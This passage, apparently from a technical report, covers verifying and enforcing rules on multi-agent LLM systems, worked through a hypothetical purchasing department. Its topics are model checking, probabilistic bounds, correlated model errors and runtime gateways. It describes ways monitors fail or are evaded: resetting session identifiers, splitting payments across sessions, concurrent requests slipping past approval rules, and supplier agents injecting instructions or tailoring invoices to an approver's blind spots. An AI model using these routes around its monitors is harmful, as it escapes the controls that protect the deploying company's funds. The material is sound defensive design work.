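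The proof turns any Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, into a system of three agents. Two of them form a coalition that must keep the system out of an error state forever. The third agent's choices split the run into many branches, each representing part of the machine's memory tape. The coalition's members cannot tell certain neighbouring branches apart, so they have to act identically in both, which carries information from one part of the tape to the next. They can avoid the error only by imitating the machine step by step, and they can do this forever exactly when the machine never halts. A checker that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

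This result does not affect the signature check, which searches all paths of a finite model and always ends. For coalition formulas, Berthon, Maubert and Murano show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) that checking is decidable for systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. An approver and a payer agent might fit this pattern, but competing suppliers would not, since each knows its own costs but not the others'.

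A cruder solution is to treat the buyer and payer agents as a single player that sees everything, which gives the coalition more power than it really has. Extra information can only add strategies, so if this stronger player cannot force an unsigned payment, the real agents cannot either. The check again takes polynomial time, but it may report attacks that the real agents could not coordinate.

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the exaggeration can be. Two robots try to push an object past a sliding door that an opponent controls. They are almost certain to succeed if they share a hidden source of random choices, but if each randomises alone, the opponent can limit their chance of success to one in three.

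### Reducing the number of states

A decidable check can still take too long to run. Six agents with 20 local states each have 20⁶, or 64 million, combined states, and twelve such agents have 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A program that examined a million states a second would need about a minute for the six agents and 130 years for the twelve. Even a check that runs in time polynomial in the size of the combined model can become impractical, because the model grows exponentially with the number of agents.

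Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging those that differ only in details that seem irrelevant to the rule. For the original version of Bound 1, the amount of a payment can be reduced from a million possible values in cents to two, "above €10,000" and "not above". The checker then cannot determine whether two payments that are each "not above" total more than €10,000. A careful abstraction allows for both possibilities, so the checker raises a false alarm over two payments of €3,000. If the abstraction instead treats every such total as "not above", the checker misses the two €9,000 payments on one order.

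When agents are interchangeable, symmetry reduction shrinks the model by recording only how many agents are in each local state. For twelve identical agents, this cuts 4 × 10¹⁵ combined states to about 141 million. Agents built on different language models can still count as identical if they have the same permissions, because the system model lets each agent do anything it is permitted to do. But the reduced model cannot express rules about particular agents. For example, a payer agent that may serve only one supplier is no longer interchangeable with the rest.

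Partial-order reduction, used in *STV+Reductions* (2023), also reduces computation by not exploring every order of steps that do not affect one another. *STV+AGR* (2022) instead divides the system into parts and checks each under assumptions about the others.

For coalition formulas, engineers can also restrict agents to memoryless strategies, which depend only on what an agent sees at that moment. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations and has three actions in each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such strategies. Because this number is finite, checking a formula becomes decidable even with partial information. The restriction is risky for safety, however, because the checker can miss attacks that need memory. For example, a payer agent might have to remember that it has already paid half of an order if nothing it currently sees shows this.

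Aruta and colleagues search a related class of strategies, each a short ordered list of if-then rules. A language model proposes a strategy, and VITAMIN confirms or rejects it. The method reached the right outcome in 92% of cases and handled systems with up to 50 states and coalitions of 11 agents. It is well suited to finding attacks, because every confirmed strategy is real, but less suited to ruling them out, because the language model may have failed to propose one that exists.

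### Workflow graphs and Agentproof

Writing a system model by hand also takes time. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agentproof* that an email workflow with only eight steps needs about 60 lines in the language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. Their tool instead extracts the model from the developer's code. It works with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, four popular frameworks for building agents. Programs written in these frameworks already define a workflow graph, in which the nodes are steps, such as a language-model call or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them.

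One of Agentproof's checks comes close to Bound 1. It deletes every human-approval node and tests whether any path from the start still reaches a sensitive tool. If one does, that path bypasses human approval. This check is optional, and the default version tests only whether the graph contains a human node somewhere, so a workflow with the approval on the wrong branch would pass.

Agentproof checks a rule about the order of steps by turning it into an automaton and searching every combination of graph node and automaton state. Because the search follows all branches, including any the running program would never take, it misses no violation that the graph permits but may raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms it raises.

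Agentproof's structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a synthetic graph with 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows in the main evaluation were much smaller, with 5 to 12 nodes each. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves and deliberately included typical faults. Agentproof found that five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step, although some of the ten may not have needed one. It also found one missing review that randomly generated runs had failed to expose.

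A clean result from Agentproof could mislead in two ways. In LangGraph programs, it recognises human approval by the word "human" in a step's name, so it can miss a real approval step and would presumably count an automated step named "human_check" as human approval. Also, one sample policy, deploy → F approve, is supposed to ensure approval for software releases, but the automaton for rules of this form reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before an approval. A workflow that deploys once and never obtains approval would pass.

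Agentproof would not have found the reused signature, because its search follows one position in the graph at a time and cannot represent two payments in progress. The graph also contains no amounts, so it cannot express the €10,000 threshold.

### Plans made during execution

A graph check applies only to the graph as it was when the check ran. Some frameworks let a running system add agents or change the permitted moves, after which someone has to repeat the check. Many agents have no fixed workflow, so a static check cannot examine their plans in advance. For example, a buyer agent may read a supplier's reply before deciding whether to negotiate, ask another firm or split the order. Dantas and colleagues consider working without a fixed workflow the dominant mode in realistic deployments.

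The company could check each plan as soon as an agent has written it. Dantas and colleagues, citing a study by Ramani and colleagues, report that existing systems have verified plans of 5 to 30 actions. In the Ramani study, language models translated each plan into a system model for a model checker. GPT-5 classified whether plans met their rules with an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. But nobody had verified that the generated system models meant the same as the plans. Long software tasks can involve hundreds of actions, and an agent may abandon a checked plan as soon as something unexpected happens.

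Rules that a tool enforces avoid much of this difficulty. The system model for the signature rule includes payer agents that may request a payment at any time, but no plan. The proof therefore covers plans that agents invent later, as long as the agents gain no new tools or permissions. The difficulty remains for rules that no tool enforces, such as "the buyer agent compares three bids before it orders".

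### Proving that a conversation keeps its form

Agents can also fail because a message arrives out of turn or never arrives. Session types address this by specifying which messages the participants may exchange and in what order. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) outlines the classical method for several participants. An architect writes a global type describing the whole protocol. From this, an algorithm derives a local type for each participant, containing only the messages that participant sends or receives. A type checker then compares each participant's program with its local type. If every program passes, no participant receives a message it cannot handle, and the group cannot deadlock (wait for one another forever).

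In the purchasing department, the global type might begin with the buyer agent sending a request to all three suppliers. Each supplier answers with a bid or a refusal. The buyer then sends an order to one bidder and a rejection to any other bidders, and the winner sends an invoice to the approver. A supplier's local type would cover only that supplier's part in the exchange. The supplier receives a request and sends a bid or a refusal. If it bids, it then receives an order or a rejection, and if it receives an order, it sends an invoice.

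If the buyer's program waits for three bids and a supplier that doesn't want the work stays silent, the buyer waits forever. The session type prevents this by requiring the supplier to send an explicit refusal, and the type checker rejects any buyer program that does not handle one.

Junge and colleagues also describe a newer approach that checks the local types together, without a global type. It treats every decision that depends on data as if any of its outcomes were possible, much like a language model's choices. This can reduce a program with infinitely many states to a finite model, which their tool translates for PRISM, a model checker that can also handle probabilities.

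A type checker can check the program around a language model, but it can't establish in advance what the model will do. *Concordat* (2026) therefore checks the protocol when a developer defines the agent, then withholds any tool that the protocol does not allow at a given point while the agent runs. In its main example, an airline's agent must describe a change to a booking and obtain the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. Most frameworks state this rule only in the model's instructions, whereas Concordat can withhold the tool for changing bookings until the customer has agreed.

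Developers often create a specialised agent by extending an existing one, and the new version could lose a safeguard. Concordat hides the steps that the extension added and rejects the new version if any of its possible runs would have been illegal for the original. It also divides an agent's budget when the agent hands over part of a task, so that two agents cannot both spend the same money.

Session types constrain the form of a conversation but not its content, so a supplier agent can follow its type exactly and still bid €120 for an order that would cost it €80 to fill. The purchasing company also cannot type-check the programs of outside suppliers. It can only refuse out-of-turn messages while the agents are running.

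## Estimating and bounding the probability of failure

Bound 2 allows a wrong payment on at most one order in 10,000. A search over all paths can establish whether a wrong payment is possible, but not how often one occurs. To check such a bound, engineers need a system model that assigns probabilities to its steps, and evidence that those probabilities are right.

### Markov chains, decision processes and games

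The simplest system model with probabilities is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to every other state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Suppose the buyer agent in the constructed purchasing department gets 1 order in 100 wrong, for example by entering a price that differs from the supplier's bid. The approver agent compares invoices with the original bids and misses 1 in 50 of these errors. A Markov chain for one order moves from "order placed" to "order wrong" with probability 0.01, and from there to "wrong payment" with probability 0.02. If the approver's misses are independent of the buyer's errors, the probability of a wrong payment is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 order in 5,000, which is twice the limit.

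When the workflow contains a loop, multiplying probabilities along one path is not enough. If the approver sends a wrong order back to the buyer agent, which may get it wrong again, infinitely many paths lead to a wrong payment. To cover them all with one equation, let *x* be the probability that a new order eventually ends in a wrong payment. Then *x* = 0.01 × (0.02 + 0.98*x*), because the approver either misses a wrong order or sends it back. The solution is about 0.000202, slightly higher than without the loop. For a larger model, a probabilistic model checker such as the widely used PRISM or Storm sets up one such equation per state and solves them together. As Volk, Heck and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), these programs can compute the probability itself or report whether it stays below a threshold, such as the one in the PCTL formula for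 Bound 2.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain to include choices whose probabilities are unknown. In each state an agent picks one of several actions, and each action has its own probabilities for what happens next. Fixing a policy, or strategy for choosing actions, turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Suppose the approver agent can give an order a full check, which misses 1 error in 50, or a quick check, which misses 1 in 10, and nobody can predict which it will pick. The rate of wrong payments then lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model checker computes both limits and can also return the policy that produces the higher rate. A guarantee has to use the higher rate because the agent's choices are unpredictable, which is also why the earlier searches considered every action a language model's permissions allow.

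That worst case treats every choice as hostile, including the company's own. A stochastic game instead divides the choices among players with different aims. Suppose a supplier agent can falsify either the quantity or the price on an invoice, and the approver has time to examine only one of them closely. The approver misses 1 in 50 falsifications in the one it examines closely and 1 in 5 in the other. If it always examines the price, the supplier falsifies the quantity and succeeds 20% of the time. If the approver chooses between them at random with equal probability, the supplier succeeds 11% of the time whichever it falsifies. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes values like this, the best probability that a coalition of players can guarantee against all the others.

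These answers are exact for the model, up to a small numerical error, but the model's probabilities may be wrong. If the approver's true miss rate is 1 in 10 but the model uses 1 in 50, the checker will return a wrong-payment rate of 1 in 5,000 when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Storm also accepts interval MDPs, which give a range for each uncertain probability. With a miss rate anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the rate of wrong payments lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Justifying the range still requires a statistical claim about the deployment, which rests on a sample and can be wrong by chance.

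### When the approver shares the buyer's blind spots

The figure of 1 in 5,000 holds only if the approver catches the buyer's errors as reliably as it caught the errors the company tested it on. As with the suppliers' faulty invoices, that may not be true if both agents run on the same language model. If the approver misses half of the buyer's errors, wrong payments occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. This is fifty times the bound, even though the buyer is as accurate as before and the approver may still catch 49 in 50 errors from other sources.

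More checks of the same kind may not help. If the approver always misses the errors that get through, running it ten times leaves the rate at 1 in 200. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such stacks of checks and concludes that developers must measure a checker's miss rate on errors made by the model it checks, not on synthetic errors or a third party's errors.

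Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall would arise even without shared errors, since weaker models can outvote the best one. In *The Oracle's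 Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These figures measure how often wrong answers coincide, not how often an approver overlooks a buyer's error, so none of them can replace "half" in the purchasing example. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which each model judges answers known to be wrong, some its own and some from other models, with their source hidden. The analysis compares how often the model accepts each kind, adjusting for how lenient the model is overall and how convincing each source's errors are. A company could run the same test on its buyer and approver.

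Using different language models for the two agents should help, though less than if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 programs, written by coding agents from one specification, on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a different language model may not fix. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that three-program votes achieved 43% of the improvement expected with independent failures, and less than 30% when one language model had written all three programs.

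The most encouraging evidence comes from a task closer to the approver's. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. These figures don't prove that the errors are independent. Two judges that each erred independently in 10% of cases would both be wrong in only about 5% of the cases where at least one was.

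A cautious analyst can drop the assumption that failures are independent. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the known failure rates, whatever the correlations. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file, and the tool fails with probability *p*, treating the runs as independent gives a risk of *p*². But a tool that overlooks a name on the first pass will overlook it again, so the true risk remains *p*. For Bound 2, suppose the company knows only that the buyer errs on 1% of orders and that the approver would overlook an error on 2% of orders. That 2% could include every order the buyer gets wrong, so the company can guarantee only that the probability of an error getting through is at most 1 in 100, a hundred times the bound.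 To lower that limit, it needs data on how often both fail on the same order.

### How many failure-free orders are enough

Counting wrong payments in the deployment itself avoids the problem of shared blind spots, because the count includes their effect. The company then has to work out how many orders it needs to audit.

If wrong payments occurred at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability that *n* independent orders would all go right is 0.9999^*n*. The company wants *n* large enough to make this probability at most 5%:

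0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 failure-free orders, or three months of business, therefore support Bound 2 with 95% confidence. This means that a department over the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record, not that the department has a 95% probability of being safe. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, as a rule of thumb *n* failure-free orders support a rate of at most 3/*n*. One failure-free month of 10,000 orders supports only a rate of at most 3 in 10,000, which is three times what management allows.

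A single wrong payment raises the number of orders required to about 47,400. This figure comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula that works for any number of failures. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also use it for the failure rates of tools.

Even a department that keeps the bound can easily fail the test. If its failure rate is half the permitted rate, or 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 orders without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

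Measuring the agents separately does not reduce the number of live orders the company needs. Suppose the limit is 1 uncaught error in 10,000 orders and the buyer errs on exactly 1 order in 100. The approver may then miss at most 1 in 100 of the buyer's errors, and catching 299 errors without a miss would support that with 95% confidence. But the buyer would take about 30,000 orders to make 299 errors. The company could plant errors instead, but these might differ from real ones. It would be better to run the buyer on past orders for which the right answer is known and give its mistakes to the approver. The company would then also have to allow for uncertainty in the buyer's error rate.

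All of these numbers depend on the orders being independent. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a small language model answered each prompt eight times while an automatic checker scored the answers. The checker's errors were so correlated that eight answers gave only as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent answers would. Repeat orders for one product from one supplier could be similarly correlated. If the 30,000 orders came in groups of eight with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to roughly 6,400 independent orders and could not support an upper bound on the failure rate below about 1 in 2,100.

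### When the sample stops representing the deployment

Even a perfect trial gives evidence only about the conditions in which it took place. After an update to the language model behind the buyer or the approver, the three months of records no longer describe the agents in use. The new version may be better on average but still make errors that the approver has never faced.

A new supplier changes the mix of orders but not the agents. Suppose it receives 5% of orders, and its unusual invoice format leads to a wrong payment on 1 in 500 of them. That adds 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate, which uses up the entire allowance. The old sample contains none of this supplier's invoices.

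An adaptive opponent is worse, because it tailors its invoices to the approver's weaknesses. An approver that misses 1 fault in 50 may do so because it always overlooks one type of fault, which makes up 2% of the sample. A supplier agent that discovers this type can send nothing else, and the miss rate on its invoices then rises from 2% to 100%, however large the sample was. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state that their limits hold only if attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. They suggest two possible justifications for this assumption: either the tool receives only trusted inputs, or its developers have made it robust to manipulation. The first does not apply to an approver that reads suppliers' invoices.

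A statistical guarantee therefore has to state the versions, suppliers and conditions it covers, and any change to them calls for a reassessment.

### Simulating the system model

Testing on live orders is slow, and every failure costs the company money. Statistical model checking instead simulates a model of the system. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. A computer generates random runs of the model, counts the runs in which a given event occurs, and calculates a confidence interval for the event's probability. Because the method doesn't have to store every state, it can handle models with billions of states that are too large to check exactly.

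A computer can simulate 30,000 orders far faster than a company can process them. But the simulated approver misses 1 error in 50 because an engineer entered that number, so more runs only make the estimate of the model's failure probability more precise.

Open choices also make simulation harder, because a simulation can follow only one policy at a time. D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies at random, identifying each by a 32-bit number. They point out that such sampling can always miss the best policy, and a company looking for the most dangerous policy has the same problem. If a sampled policy produces wrong payments at a rate clearly above 1 in 10,000, the model violates Bound 2. If none does, the model may still violate the bound, because the sample may have missed the worst policy. Testing many policies also requires stricter confidence levels, because about five of every 100 separate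 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance.

### Learning the probabilities from recorded runs

Engineers can also estimate the probabilities from recordings of agents at work. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor this way and tests it on simulated household robots and self-driving cars.

A domain expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on 31 of those times, which gives a probability of about 17%. Laplace smoothing adds one to the count of every physically possible move, so that a move missing from the recorded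 runs does not get a probability of zero.

The result is a Markov chain. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that it will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that it can reconsider.

With enough recorded runs, the method has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that, with a stated confidence, the computed probability of staying safe lies within a stated distance of the true one. At 95% confidence and a distance of 0.1, which is a thousand times the limit in Bound 2, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. Wang and colleagues used 30, so the guarantee does not apply to the monitors they tested. It also would not cover a poor choice of facts. If the agent's next move depends on something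 the states leave out, such as an earlier instruction, the probabilities can be wrong however many runs the developers collect.

The practical results are more impressive than the formal ones. Without a monitor, a household agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the monitor issued warnings at a threshold of 0.9, the unsafe rate fell to 14.07% and task completion fell to 47.74%. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced the unsafe rate to 2.60%, but the agent then completed only 10.42% of its tasks.

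In the driving tests, warning time and false alarms depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.3, the monitor warned of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. Its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run.

For the purchasing department, the hardest part would be choosing the chain's states. The monitor can detect that the approver has cleared an invoice, but an audit may take weeks to show that the payment was wrong. The company could learn a chain from orders it has already audited if visible signs, such as a price far above the previous one, predict the errors well enough.

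Unlike ProbGuard, which learns its model only before deployment, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps learning as the agent works. It records each step, updates an MDP from the observed frequencies, and regularly uses Storm to recompute measures such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps to the end. For an agent that repairs software, a very high expected number of steps would suggest that it is repeating steps without making progress, and the system could stop it.

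Continual learning helps with gradual change, but it is poorly suited to rare failures. If the estimates rest on frequencies alone, then after 1,000 orders without a wrong payment, the learned probability of a wrong payment is zero. Old records also continue to influence the estimates after an update. AgentGuard is a proof of concept in which developers define the states by hand, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how well it works. He leaves stochastic games and PRISM-games, which multi-agent deployments would need, to future work.

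### Reading the probabilities from the language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMCHECKER, a tool that uses these probabilities to build a Markov chain whose states are partial texts. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given property, such as bias.

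The number of possible texts is enormous, so LLMCHECKER follows only the most likely tokens at each step. It stops adding tokens once their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or it has a set maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single final state that it does not explore. For Google's Gemma model, the three most likely tokens were enough on average to reach 90%.

The answer is exact for the texts that remain, but small omissions add up. If the tool keeps exactly 90% of the probability at every step, the texts it has explored after ten tokens account for 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the total. Any of the other 65% could be harmful, so to be safe an analyst would have to count all of it as harmful. For a ten-token reply to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 on that basis, the tool would have to keep at least 99.999% at each step, and the number of texts would probably become unmanageable.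 The result also applies to only one starting text, and each supplier's invoice would give the approver a new one.

### What each method needs and proves

| Method | What it needs | What it establishes | What could still break Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilistic checking | A system model small enough to solve, with a probability or range for each chance event | The worst-case probability in that model | Wrong probabilities or a missing correlation |
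| Statistical model checking | A system model that a computer can run, and a policy for each open choice | A confidence interval for the model's probability under that policy | The same faults, or a worse policy that nobody sampled |
| Counting failures in the deployment | About 30,000 audited, independent orders without a failure | An upper limit on the rate under the trial's conditions, with 95% confidence | A change in the agents, suppliers or opponents |
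| A learned Markov model | Many recorded runs and a good choice of states | Probabilities within a stated margin of the true ones, if the states capture everything relevant | A margin wider than the bound, or a failure that the records don't contain |
| Bounded checking of outputs | Access to the language model's token probabilities | The exact probability of an event among the likeliest texts | Texts outside the explored set |

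For Bound 2, the company should start with the exact check, because it takes little work and can rule out a design immediately. The department fails this check, with 1 wrong payment in 5,000 even if we optimistically assume independence. The calculation also shows that, if the buyer's error rate stays at 1 in 100, the approver must catch at least 99% of the buyer's own errors to meet the bound. The company can test a new approver against that target on past orders within days, and audit live orders for three months only if the approver passes.

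## Enforcing rules while the agents run

The proofs about Bound 1 assume that the payment tool refuses forbidden transfers. A runtime monitor blocks forbidden actions by any tool. It is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action against rules before the action takes effect. This kind of monitor applies a fixed rule before any money moves, whereas ProbGuard's warnings depend on estimated probabilities and a fine comes after the harm.

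### The path of one tool call

A language model produces only text, so an agent cannot pay anyone until another program acts on that text. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, therefore proposes running each agent in a closed environment and checking every action at its single opening, called a gateway.

Suppose the payer agent in the hypothetical purchasing department wants to pay a €12,000 invoice. It writes a structured request specifying the transfer tool, the order, the supplier's account and the amount. This request is only a proposal, which the gateway intercepts and turns into a query with a fixed form. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the query contains the requester's identity, the tool, the resource it would be used on and the context, which includes the tool's arguments and details such as the time of day.

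A policy engine then checks the request against the company's rules. Cedar, AWS's open-source language for writing such rules, has "permit" rules and "forbid" rules. A request goes through only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The company might permit the payer agent to use the transfer tool, but forbid any transfer that takes an order's total above €10,000 unless a human has signed for that total. If nobody has signed, the €12,000 request matches both rules, so the engine blocks it. The engine also blocks requests to use any tool the rules don't mention, because no permit rule matches them.

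When the engine permits a request, the gateway calls the tool and passes the result back to the agent. When the engine refuses, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else, such as asking for a signature. The gateway logs both outcomes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, part of the documentation for one such gateway, distinguishes three kinds of log entry: an authorised request, a response from a successful tool call, and an error, which covers both refusals and tool failures.

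### What the guarantee rests on

A rule in the agent's prompt gives no guarantee, because the language model processes it as text, just like the invoices and messages. The model may misapply the rule or follow a supplier's hidden instruction instead, and nobody can check every text it might receive. Brooker accepts that careful prompting raises an agent's success rate, but he considers it insufficient for safety because the flexibility people use agents for also makes their behaviour hard to constrain from within. His example of outside control is a gateway that limits each refund to the original purchase price and allows one refund per order. Total refunds then cannot exceed total sales, whatever a customer persuades the agent to attempt.

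The gateway's guarantee has assumptions too, but none of them concerns the language model:

- The gateway is the only way out. The agent's environment must block all other network traffic.
- The policy engine applies the rules correctly, and agents cannot change them. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a design in which agents never see the policy logic or touch the stored history.
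- Each request carries the right identity. Strands Agents refuses every call if it cannot establish who is asking.
- The facts that the rules refer to, such as signatures, are genuine. Rules about past actions also need a reliable log. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), that means trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names and durable storage.
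- Each tool does only what the author of the rules thinks it does. If the tool for correcting an order also triggers an automatic payment, a rule about the transfer tool will miss it.

Most of these parts are ordinary software that engineers can test or verify. But the monitor covers only agents behind the gateway, so it does not cover outside suppliers' agents.

### AgentSpec and the cost of a check

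*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. A rule for Bound 1 would trigger when the payer agent calls the transfer tool. If the order's total would pass €10,000 and nobody has signed for it, the rule would hold the payment until a human confirms it. *AgentSpec* applies the same form to agents that run code, to robots and to self-driving cars.

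The strength of the guarantee depends on which enforcement step is used. Holding the payment prevents the harm however the agent reacts. AgentSpec can also have the agent re-examine its own action. This may catch careless mistakes, but it returns the decision to the language model, so it can't support a structural guarantee.

The enforcement step also affects the overhead. Comparing an amount with €10,000 takes negligible time next to the seconds a language model may need to write the request. Self-examination adds at least one more model call. Checking rules about past actions has an overhead between these two, and InfoQ reports that it can take longer as the log grows.

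Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but find that existing guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Multi-agent deployments need guarantees over longer sequences, because agents hand work to one another and there may be no single monitor that observes the whole sequence.

### Permissions that shrink with each handover

When one agent delegates a task to another, it should pass on only permissions that it holds itself. It may narrow them but not widen them. If P₀ is the set of actions that the company permits at the start, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive, then

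Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

where ⊆ means "is contained in". No chain of handovers, however long, can end with an agent that may do something the company did not permit at the start. Brooker describes the first link: in the simplest case, an agent works for a human user and inherits a subset of that user's permissions.

Suppose instead that the payer agent has a standing permission to pay any supplier. Any agent that can message the payer can then try to use that permission through it. The buyer agent has no right to make payments, but it gains that ability in practice if the payer does whatever the buyer asks.

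With shrinking permissions, the payer has no standing permission. For each order, the company issues a permission to pay up to the order's value into the chosen supplier's registered account. The approver agent, which has no access to the transfer tool, holds this permission and passes it to the payer after clearing the invoice. The payer can give a helper agent permission to pay €3,000 of the amount, but cannot raise the limit or change the account. If a supplier agent persuades the payer to pay a different firm, the payer cannot make the payment because it has no permission for that firm's account.

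To enforce this, the gateway must identify whom each agent is acting for. In AWS's gateway, a token carries that identity from one component to the next. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that rules about past actions work only if every component in the chain forwards the token, including any the customer built.

Requiring that a delegated permission not exceed the original does not limit the combined total. A payer with permission to spend €9,000 could give a copy to each of two helpers. Neither copy exceeds the original, but together they allow €18,000, which is another form of the split-payment flaw. The payer could divide the €9,000 between the helpers, as Concordat does with budgets. Otherwise, both helpers' spending must count against one shared record.

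### One record for all monitors

Cedar cannot express a running total, because it evaluates each request without regard to what happened before. In 2026, AWS therefore released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. A Dogwood rule can add up the transfers within a time window and refuse the next one if the sum would reach a limit.

A small difference in wording can defeat a rule that caps a total. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 are requested at the same moment, against a combined limit of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers (responses), it permits all three because none has completed yet. Adding up requests instead would block the third, which brings the total to $6,000.

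AWS's documented pattern for single-use approvals appears to have the same weakness. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. If two payer agents send requests before either transfer completes, the rule as written permits both. The model checker found this same sequence in the first draft of the payment tool. Counting requests instead of completed transfers would not help, because the count would include the request being checked and the rule would block every transfer. The pattern still needs the indivisible step that fixed the payment tool.

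A monitor can also miss a violation if it checks only part of the payment history. AWS's gateway keeps a separate history for each session (a series of related calls under one identifier) and does not carry totals over between sessions. If the two payer agents work in different sessions, each can pay €9,000 on the same order, and each history will contain only one payment. The caller also supplies the identifier, so an agent that controls its own identifier can reset its total by changing it. AWS states in its documentation that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller.

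A trusted program could use the order number as the identifier, so that all payments on one order share a history. This would still not be enough for Bound 1, because a purchase order can stay open for weeks and AWS limits the time window to 24 hours. If the second half of a split invoice arrives two days after the first, the rule counts only the second half. Adding or changing a history rule also ends the active sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. Sessions do not extend across AWS regions or accounts. These restrictions may still suit a task that lasts minutes.

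A monitor can't calculate the running total of payments from its own log, because some payments may be recorded only in other monitors' logs. The total therefore belongs in the payment tool's database, and every monitor has to check it before a payment goes out.

With a shared record, payments must stop whenever the database is unavailable. The company could avoid this by giving each of its two payer agents a fixed allowance of €5,000 per order without a signature. Their combined unsigned payments on an order could then never exceed €10,000, even if the monitors never communicated. But a single payment of €9,000, which the bound allows, would now need a signature.

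### Labels that follow data

Permissions control which actions an agent may take, but a permitted action can still use the wrong information. Labels address this by recording where data came from or who may see it. Anything a program derives from the data inherits its labels.

Suppose a supplier agent sends an invoice with a note that its bank details have changed. The payer agent believes the note and requests a transfer to the new account. The account number still carries the label "from the supplier", and the paying company's rule allows transfers only to account numbers labelled "from the supplier register". The monitor therefore blocks the transfer without assessing whether the note is genuine.

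AWS's documentation gives a simpler rule with a similar purpose. It permits a transfer only if a lookup tool returned the same account number in the same session within the last hour. This rule compares values instead of tracking labels, and it stops an agent from paying into an invented account. By itself, it would let the payer look up one supplier and pay it for another supplier's order, so the company would also have to require that the account belong to the supplier on that order.

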